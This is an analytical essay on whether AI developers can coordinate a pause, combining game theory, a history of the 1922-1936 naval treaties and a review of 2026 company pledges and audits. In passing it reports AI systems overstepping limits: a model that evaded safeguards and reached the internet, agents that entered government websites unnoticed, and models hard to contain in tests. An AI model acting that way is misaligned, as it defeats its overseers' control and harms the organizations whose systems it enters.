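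As costs fall, more companies and governments will likely be able to build a model of a given capability. Suppose the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $37 million in three years, which many more of them could afford. In a race, the leaders would by then have moved on to more expensive models, so the number at the frontier could stay small. In a pause, the frontier stays where it is and becomes cheaper to reach, so a successful pause can increase the number of parties that have to keep it.

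Copying makes catching up even easier. A company that trains its own model on a rival's answers can skip some of the research needed to make it capable. One that starts from an open-weight model does not have to pay for pretraining. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so if only the developers of closed models paused, anyone with enough hardware might soon have a model as good as theirs.

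An agreement would have to include the developers of open-weight models from the start. Only a few companies train the best of these models, so only those few have to agree on limits before a release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, restraint would depend on what all of them do with it.

The supply of chips helps keep the number of frontier developers small. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But chip supply does much less to limit who can train somewhat weaker models. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only a few thousand chips, which a developer can rent. Controls on new sales would not affect chips that customers already own.

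### Whether two governments are the real parties

Ten developers might act as only two parties if the American and Chinese governments can each bind their own companies. Schelling considered a large prisoner's dilemma in which the players are split into two equal groups, each acting as a bloc. The game between the blocs may still be a prisoner's dilemma, or it may become chicken, a trust game or harmony.

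Suppose each government controls five of the ten developers. If it makes all five hold back, each gives up 4.5 and gains 5 from the group's restraint. The government therefore gains by holding them back whatever the other government does. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game because each government takes into account how its developers' choices affect one another.

If restraint meant giving up 7 instead of 4.5, the two governments would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but repeated dealings would solve it more easily. Under grim trigger, the governments would need a δ of 0.40, compared with 0.67 for ten developers acting separately.

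These numbers don't account for rivalry between the US and China. The US government gains little when one American company overtakes another, so much of the commercial temptation disappears once the government decides for all of them, but the temptation to get ahead of China remains. Treating governments as the parties therefore does more to limit competition for customers than competition for power.

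Companies may also escape their governments' control. They can train models in data centers abroad, or hide work from regulators who know less about it than they do. Their researchers can move to another country. The two governments would then be promising restraint that they could not fully enforce.

Countries outside an agreement could also undermine it. Barrett warns that when only some countries cut their emissions, polluting industries tend to move to the others. If the United States and China paused AI development, investors and researchers would similarly have reason to move to countries that had not. Oye notes that cooperation is easier with fewer parties, but limiting the number usually reduces the benefits and harms outsiders, who may respond by undermining the agreement or trying to widen it.

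However, outsiders would find it hard to build a frontier model without advanced chips, so the two governments might not need every country to join. They would need the countries that make the chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If each party were 95% likely to comply, going from two parties to six would lower the chance that all comply from 90% to 74%. Six would be enough only while training a dangerous model took more chips than outsiders already had.

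## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between the world wars, five naval powers limited their battleships under better conditions for restraint than AI developers are likely to have. There were few parties, the ships were too large to hide, and each took about three years to build. The limits held for more than a decade but then collapsed, so these advantages are not enough by themselves.

### The bargain of 1922

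The United States, Britain and Japan had been allies in the First World War, but by 1920 they were planning to outbuild one another. The US government had announced plans for a fleet of 50 modern battleships, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster ships with less armor). At a conference in Washington in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes shocked the other delegations by listing the ships that each country should scrap. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Its text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

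The treaty limited aircraft carriers and capital ships, which were mainly battleships and battlecruisers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the French and Italian shares work out to 1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a new one until November 1931. The United States had to scrap 28 capital ships within 18 months, 13 of them unfinished, but it could convert two of these into aircraft carriers.

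The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not Hawaii or Singapore.

Each government had its own reasons to sign. Congress was reluctant to pay for a bigger American fleet, and President Warren Harding wanted a success that would unite his party. The historian Roger Dingman reports in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Harding planned to be patient with the other powers at first and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" Britain was cutting its budget and saw little risk of war with the United States. France accepted a small battleship fleet after winning concessions on cruisers and submarines, and Italy won equality with France.

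Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan would lose a naval arms race against a much richer country. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that a treaty would make the American fleet less of a threat. But Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of American strength rather than the 60% the treaty gave them. They expected to fight the American fleet in two halves, one from each ocean. Japan would outnumber the first half by 7 to 5 with a 70% ratio, but by only 6 to 5 with 60%.

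The ban on fortifications partly made up for this difference, because an American fleet that crossed the Pacific would have no strong base near Japan. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so Hughes knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60%.

### What the treaty achieved

The navies scrapped their ships as agreed, and governments cut their naval budgets. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with restraining some arms spending for over a decade, though other kinds of arming continued. Dingman writes that present-day historians generally agree that the treaties reduced defense spending and improved relations between the powers.

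The treaty may not have been the only reason for this restraint. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that each country's economic circumstances were the real limit on its navy. Congress might well have canceled many of the planned American ships anyway. But it seems less likely that the United States would have scrapped so many unfinished ships if Britain and Japan had not made sacrifices too.

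Competition soon moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a country could have. Navies treated the maximum as a target and raced to build 10,000-ton cruisers. Japan designed the aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* to stay below 10,000 tons because the treaty did not count smaller carriers. A later treaty closed that loophole but exempted warships under 600 tons, so Italy, Japan and France designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption.

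Designers also took advantage of the treaty's definitions. A ship's official tonnage excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Britain used this water as part of the torpedo protection in its *Nelson*-class battleships, which made the ships safer without adding to their official tonnage.

Some of the substitutes proved more useful than battleships. Without forward bases in the Pacific, American admirals put more effort into aircraft carriers and long-range submarines, and Dingman argues that this left them better prepared for the Pacific war. Limits on one weapon can therefore speed up the development of a better one. Kaplan is concerned that a limit on pretraining would similarly push AI companies toward reinforcement learning.

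### Failure at Geneva, success in London

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined to attend. The Americans proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and wanted to use most of their share for 25 large cruisers that could cross the Pacific. The British wanted 70 cruisers totaling about 560,000 tons to protect the empire's trade routes, and preferred smaller ships.

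The talks failed, and Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, says Anglo-American relations reached their lowest point that year. The main problem was disagreement over terms rather than cheating, much as in Fearon's model of bargaining, even though the two governments had little reason to fight each other. The same tonnage would have been a much tighter limit for a country with a worldwide empire to protect than for one without.

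Dingman also blames poor preparation. Each delegation misjudged what the others would accept, and no president or prime minister had staked his reputation on success. Just before the talks, an American admiral threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

By 1930 the stock market had crashed, and all three governments wanted to save money. They sent senior politicians to a new conference in London, where they agreed on limits for every major type of warship.

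| | Heavy cruisers | Heavy cruiser tonnage | Light cruiser tonnage | Destroyer tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 150,000 |
| Britain | 15 | 147,000 | 192,200 | 150,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 105,500 |

The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. It allowed Britain more light cruisers than the United States in exchange for fewer heavy ones, which solved the problem that had made the Geneva conference fail.

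The treaty allowed Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would still have 72% of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935. The compromise made the treaty possible, but it also meant that Japan's position would begin to worsen just as the next conference was due, which gave its admirals a strong reason to want different terms.

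### How Japan left

Japan's navy had split into two groups. The Treaty Faction, which Katō Tomosaburō had encouraged until his death in 1923, thought limits protected Japan from a race it could not win. The Fleet Faction gathered around another admiral, Katō Kanji, who had declared that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the 60% ratio.

In 1930, Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty past the Fleet Faction. Six weeks after he won final approval for it, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Over the following years, Katō Kanji and his allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

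The Japanese army invaded Manchuria, in northeastern China, in 1931. The League of Nations condemned the invasion, and Japan announced in 1933 that it would leave the League. The invasion did not breach the naval treaty, but it violated the Nine-Power Treaty, a separate agreement on China signed at the same conference. The invasion also gave Japan more to defend against American pressure, so Japan became less willing to accept a fleet too weak to keep the United States out of East Asia.

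Japan now demanded a "common upper limit", which would allow it as large a navy as Britain or the United States. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) told the Senate that the United States objected because countries differed in their needs and vulnerability, so equal navies would give Japan superiority. The American and British fleets had more than one ocean to cover, while Japan could concentrate its ships near home.

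Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, that it would end the Washington treaty. Ambassador Saito, who delivered the notice, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Under the treaty, the limits would remain in force for two more years.

A second London conference opened in December 1935. Japan's delegates walked out on January 15, 1936, when the other powers refused parity, and the old limits expired at the end of that year.

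### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It limited the size of each ship but not the size of each fleet. Capital ships could still weigh up to 35,000 tons, but their guns could be no larger than 14 inches. Each country had to send the others its building program every year and details of each ship at least four months before starting construction, but it did not have to publish either.

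The treaty allowed its members to respond to countries that had not joined. If Japan or Italy did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. What officials called the escalator clause also let members exceed the treaty's limits if an outsider built a ship that broke them, but only after giving their reasons and consulting one another for three months.

Japan rejected the 14-inch limit on guns on March 27, 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of debates in Britain's Parliament. It had already told Britain that it opposed limits on the size of guns and ships without limits on fleets. The United States and Britain had both planned new battleships around the 14-inch limit, which put them at a disadvantage when Japan refused it. The United States gave its two *North Carolina*-class battleships 16-inch guns, but their armor could not reliably stop shells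 of that size because engineers had designed it to stop 14-inch shells. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new battleships because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months.

Time reported that in early 1938 Britain, France and the United States heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked if this was true. Japan refused to say. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), a telegram to the American embassy in London, Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He wanted to invoke the escalator clause anyway, because Japan's refusal to share information affected American security.

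Hull's suspicion was correct. Four months earlier, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Japan was free to do so because its treaty obligations had expired.

On June 30, 1938, Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that Britain had wanted a lower figure and planned to stop at 40,000 tons for the time being. *Navy Strength*, an April newspaper report held by Papers Past, states that France had said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher. Japan was already building bigger ships when, according to the same report, Japanese naval circles warned that American escalation would force it to do so.

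The escalator clause let members match an outsider without abandoning the rest of their agreement, but it also let one outsider raise the limit for everyone. The remaining rules lasted until war broke out in Europe in September 1939.

### Whether cheating destroyed the system

Several countries exceeded the limits while they were still bound by them.

| Ships | Limit (tons) | Actual tonnage |
|---|---|---|
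| Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers | 10,000 each | Well over 11,000 each |
| Italy's *Littorio*-class battleships | 35,000 each | More than 40,000 each |
| New French battleships begun by the end of 1936 | 70,000 in total | About 123,000 in total |
| American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 each | About 36,000 each |

Italy lied about the size of its ships. The United States relied on a rule that allowed existing ships up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack. It applied the rule to two carriers, although they were still being converted. France openly exceeded its total tonnage limit. Its government argued that Britain had undermined the system in 1935 by agreeing to let Germany build more warships than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, and that France had to respond to Germany's growing navy.

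The system collapsed because Japan gave notice, which the treaty allowed, and not because of these breaches. In the *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Coe and Vaynman explain that the powers did not need inspectors because spies and newspapers could reveal the construction of a capital ship. The British navy accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought these made little difference.

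The *Yamato* shows that espionage was less reliable for measuring ships than for counting them. Foreign governments knew that Japan was building something large, but the reported figure was at least 14,000 tons too low. Japan had much more reason to hide this ship's size than any country would have had with an ordinary battleship. A treaty that depended on exact tonnage would have needed inspectors.

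### Why Japan preferred a race

Technology is a weak explanation for the treaties' collapse. Aircraft and submarines were making battleships less useful, but Japan left to build more and bigger battleships. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and the powers did revise their limits in 1930, which counts against Davis's view that the treaty failed because it was too rigid. The powers could not agree on the ratio between their fleets.

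Many Japanese resented that ratio as an insult. Dingman argues that years of negotiation had turned navies into measures of status as well as safety, which made it harder for Japan to accept less than parity and for the other two powers to grant parity. Resentment probably helped the Fleet Faction win public support, but the faction also had a military reason to demand a larger share of tonnage, which would have improved Japan's chances in a war with the United States.

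A change in who made Japan's decisions better explains the treaty's collapse. In 1922 the Treaty Faction preferred joint limits to an arms race. By 1934 the Fleet Faction had enough power to insist on parity, and it would rather race than accept another treaty that gave Japan a lower ratio. The United States and Britain would rather race than grant parity. The rivals were now in deadlock, and better inspections could not have saved the treaty because at least one power would have refused any ratio.

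Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934) that Japan's armed forces could override its government. He wrote the dispatch two days before Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. But he also predicted that Japan would never invite a naval race, because the armed forces already took 47% of its budget and the national debt was nearly as large as a year's national income. He was right about the cost, but Japan invited a race anyway because the admirals who wanted it did not have to find the money.

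The race may also have looked less costly to Japan than it was. Grew believed that Japan had based its policy on the assumption that the United States would never build even as many ships as the treaty allowed. Congress had given Japan good reason to think so, since in the 1920s it authorized eight large cruisers and at first paid for only two. The United States saved money by staying well below its limits, but this made its threat to race less believable.

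President Franklin Roosevelt changed policy in 1934, when Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft. By then the Fleet Faction was dominant. Politicians had also stopped thinking of warships as a waste of money. In the 1920s they had expected cuts in military spending to help their economies, but in the depression of the 1930s, building warships created jobs.

The treaty's only penalty for leaving or cheating was that the other members were then free to build. A stronger penalty might have helped the Treaty Faction argue for staying. But Japan had a legal right to leave, according to an internal American telegram from the time published by the U.S. State Department, so punishing it for leaving would have been awkward. Japan had also accepted isolation over Manchuria, so moderate sanctions would probably not have changed its mind, and when the United States imposed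 a severe one by cutting off its oil in 1941, Japan went to war.

### Whether the treaties left the world better off

The historian Stephen Pelz, whom Dingman cites, argued that the failure of the last conference started a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. The American admiral and historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties themselves, which he thought had left Guam and the Philippines defenseless and the US Navy less prepared than it would have been without them.

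Morison's argument is stronger for the bases than for the ships. The treaty prevented the United States from fortifying its western Pacific islands until the end of 1936. But for most of that time it chose to have fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so the treaty was not the reason its fleet was small. Without limits, Japan could have started building its giant battleships years earlier.

Japanese writers who had lived through the war tended to view the treaties more favorably. While the limits lasted, Japan prospered and grew stronger relative to other countries. These writers thought Japan might have avoided war if its political leaders had stood up to the admirals and generals.

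### What carries over to AI

The naval treaties show that a change in payoffs can end an agreement even when its members can see one another's weapons. In Japan's case, it was enough that a different group came to decide what the country's interests were, even if the interests themselves had not changed. An agreement on AI would face the same danger after an election in the United States or a change of leaders in China.

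Everyone knew from December 1934 when the limits would end, but Britain, Japan and the United States waited for them to expire before starting new battleships. This fits the experiments in which people cooperated for much of a repeated game even though they knew which round was the last. Starting a battleship a few months early would have gained a country little, because its rivals would have had years to match it. France was the main exception, laying down the *Jean Bart* less than three weeks before the treaty expired.

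Having few parties helped, but their problems were still connected. Britain had to consider Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and its naval agreement with Germany gave France a reason to break its own limits. A bilateral AI agreement could run into similar trouble if either side made a separate arrangement with a third country.

The comparison with AI is weakest on time. The tables in the UK Foreign Office text allow three years to build a capital ship. The 1936 treaty would also have given a rival four months' notice, making 40 months' warning in total. A three-month training run with the same notice would give only seven. In 1938, four and a half months passed between Japan's refusal to answer questions and the new 45,000-ton limit. That was an eighth of the time needed to build a battleship, but it would be more than a third of the 12-month window in Gan's main example.

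A developer with a better AI model can also use it to speed up its research, whereas a country with more battleships could not use them to design better ones. Battleships were easier to give up because they were becoming less important in the 1920s, while AI is becoming more important. Scrapping a model is also less reliable than scrapping a battleship, which took years to replace, because a developer could keep a copy of the deleted model on a few drives.

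Even the two-year notice period, which served the naval powers well, could be dangerous for AI. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, so Japan's rivals had seven years to prepare. An AI developer could spend the two years stockpiling chips, then start a large training run on the day the limits ended. In Gan's example, such stockpiling more than halves the time a follower needs to catch up. A long notice period would therefore help only if the agreement also limited what the departing country could stockpile during it.

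## What AI companies have promised each other, and what binds them

The naval treaties set exact limits, and if one power broke them, its rivals were free to exceed them too. AI companies have made looser promises. During 2026 they signed joint statements and announced individual steps, but few of these limit what a company may train, and breaking the joint statements carries no legal penalty.

### Safety frameworks

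The companies made their earlier promises of restraint in safety frameworks, which list the protections each developer will have ready before its models reach dangerous levels of ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. This commitment did not depend on rivals making the same one.

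In April 2025, OpenAI amended its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from being the only careful company. It resembles tit for tat, since one company's lapse permits another's, but tit for tat deters cheating because the response hurts the cheater. A company that skips safeguards to save time may not mind much if OpenAI skips them too. OpenAI could also relax its requirements by mistake if it misjudged a rival's safeguards.

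Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone. GovAI reports that the company mainly cited a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does and a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind. This argument is strongest if one developer racing is as dangerous as two, because stopping alone then makes nobody safer. If each developer that races adds danger, as in Gan's main example, one that stopped alone would fall behind but still reduce the total risk.

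The revision also shows that an unconditional promise gives little assurance when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic gave up its promise openly and explained why, but no outsider could have prevented the change.

### From a coordinated pause to a slower pace

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development jointly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It said a useful pause would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs", rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic did not promise to pause. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July also asked for tools to slow development, but they could not commit their employers to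 using them.

Amodei's essay of September 12 proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic unconditionally only to the first step.

The leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In these statements, none of them named a limit, a date or a model that his company would not train.

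The table compares the September statements with the promises that followed.

| Promise in 2026 | Who made it | What it requires | Who checks | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development (September 12) | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI | No specific limit | Nobody | Mostly |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Employee-like access for outsiders | The evaluators | No |
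| White House Accord (September 29) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Safety controls and audits | Company staff, outside auditors and the board | No |
| Paris Call (November 9) | Ten companies and six countries | Some outside testing and shared alerts | Outside testers, where companies use them | No |
| Training delay (November 30) | Anthropic | No pretraining of its next model until January | Possibly the embedded evaluators | No |
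| Waiting period (November 30) | Anthropic | No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days | Possibly the embedded evaluators | Not for the first 14 days |

A company that broke any of these promises would risk embarrassment and trouble with its staff, but not a fine. The unconditional promises cover outside scrutiny and delays of a few weeks. For a slowdown long enough to change the race, the companies want their rivals or the government to act too.

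If developer A promises to hold back only when B does, A gives up nothing while B races. A company that planned to cheat could therefore make the same conditional promise as an honest one. An unconditional promise would lower A's payoff by 0.4 in the original prisoner's dilemma if B kept racing. Conditional promises are more useful in a trust game, where reassurance is enough for both sides to hold back. The September statements may have provided some of that reassurance, but they would not have removed a temptation to cheat.

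Amodei also described a limit on how far companies could slow down if China did not. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to improve alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). But in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Epoch AI estimates that lead at seven months on average, so American companies could not gain that extra year or two by themselves unless they first extended their lead.

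### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page document that President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on September 29. (Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

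A company could comply fully with all of this and train new models as fast as it liked. The Accord could still make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams give up safety to win, and a common minimum standard would stop them from giving up too much. But the signers left the standards to be set at later meetings.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company for what they contain. If the reports stay with the board, rivals may not learn of a breach either, and then they cannot respond to it. Suppose a breach gains a company 0.7, as it does for A, and has a 25% chance of becoming public. To deter the breach, the loss from embarrassment would have to be at least 2.8, more than the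 2.5 the company gets from joint restraint.

The companies have sometimes published embarrassing facts without being forced to. Before the Accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. But a company can only report what it notices. In late September, OpenAI acknowledged that months earlier its agents had got into websites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen says the company had not noticed. Outside auditors might catch more, if companies give them enough access.

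The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Next Web reported that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" could lead to the same kind of dispute as the wording of the Obama-Xi agreement on hacking, since a company accused of skipping a test can say the test was not appropriate. Google and Meta had signed the Accord but did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China.

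Shared alerts could be the most useful part. A developer that learns how a rival's model escaped its controls can look for the same weakness in its own systems, which helps it even if the two keep racing. Companies have less reason to send alerts than to use them, because an alert may reveal the sender's methods or frighten its customers.

### What Anthropic did alone

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier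 model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead lost the full six weeks, it would give up almost half of that lead.

But delaying one training run by six weeks delays AI progress by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has given up much less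 of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

Anthropic's new waiting period deals more directly with AI's role in AI research. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this longer wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, assuming the requirement started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement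 to a model.

Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six more generations would give the world only 84 extra days. Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for making the longer wait conditional on a guarantee that its competitors will do the same.

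Even a 14-day waiting period is worded in a way that leaves room for dispute. Someone has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier, and whether an experiment is meant to improve capabilities or safety when it might do both. Evaluators inside the company could check how employees use a model, which makes this promise easier to verify than general support for a slower pace. But Anthropic calls the waiting period itself an experiment, so it could end the policy without breaking its promise.

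### Whether conduct has changed

The clearest changes are in training and releases. OpenAI delayed training in September, but only after an internal model had evaded its safeguards and reached the internet. The company might have done this without any talk of pacing, so the delay provides little evidence about whether pledges restrain companies. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it was not a response to a specific incident. Still, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies.

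Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have taken this voluntary pause as a sign of weakness. That is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to slow down voluntarily, but investors may have expected a six-week delay to cost little. They could react differently to a year's delay.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This keeps customers from misusing them, but it does not necessarily slow the race. The company can still use an unreleased model to write code for its successor, and it can run experiments on chips that would have served customers.

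On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their company could release its strongest models safely. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. By these accounts, the companies have slowed releases more than development. Only one of Anthropic's new promises, the 14-day wait, restricts what it may do with a finished model inside the company.

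The companies have also kept raising and committing money. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Fortune reported that a securities filing earlier that month listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or eleven times what the offering raised. These commitments make a long pause much more expensive, because Anthropic would owe the money whether or not it trained new models. They do not prove that it will keep racing, since it could use the chips to serve customers or study safety.

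OpenAI, by contrast, put off its public offering. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it does not commit the company to training more slowly.

### The challenge to slow down first

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, responded to the September statements by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, people would know that their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

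Sacks is right that the companies can do more without new laws. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. But refusing to stop unilaterally does not prove a company insincere, since a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse. Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, so a company that met his challenge would be doing something he considered dangerous.

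Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose or delay its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met.

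Instead of stopping alone or waiting for a law, Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, as long as OpenAI and Google did the same and embedded evaluators confirmed it. The other companies would have to accept, propose different terms or explain why not. Anthropic would have little to lose, because the offer wouldn't bind it if they refused. Their answers would also show more about what they wanted than another endorsement of pacing would.

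### Self-regulation and the race to the top

Görgen's complaint about the Accord applies to self-regulation in general, because companies that write their own rules and receive their own audits have little to fear from breaking the rules. Amodei replies that reputation can partly substitute for an enforcer, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

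One event in September supports his view. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Employees seem to have influence too. ABC News reports that the industry's agreement came after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat AI poses to humanity, though the timing does not prove that the resignation led to the agreement.

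A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but very little speed. Rivals that copy this practice might not copy a six-month pause, because a pause could lose them the lead. Mowshowitz says that recruits may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which could mislead other companies about what attracts talent. A more serious objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build more capable AI as well as safer AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but says that a leading company has more influence on safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that it can, though less effectively.

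### Whether the pledges protect the largest companies

Critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before Sacks did, and Amodei acknowledges that they have done so for years. There is some reason for suspicion. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules were not public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy. Small developers cannot easily follow rules they have not seen, let alone argue against them.

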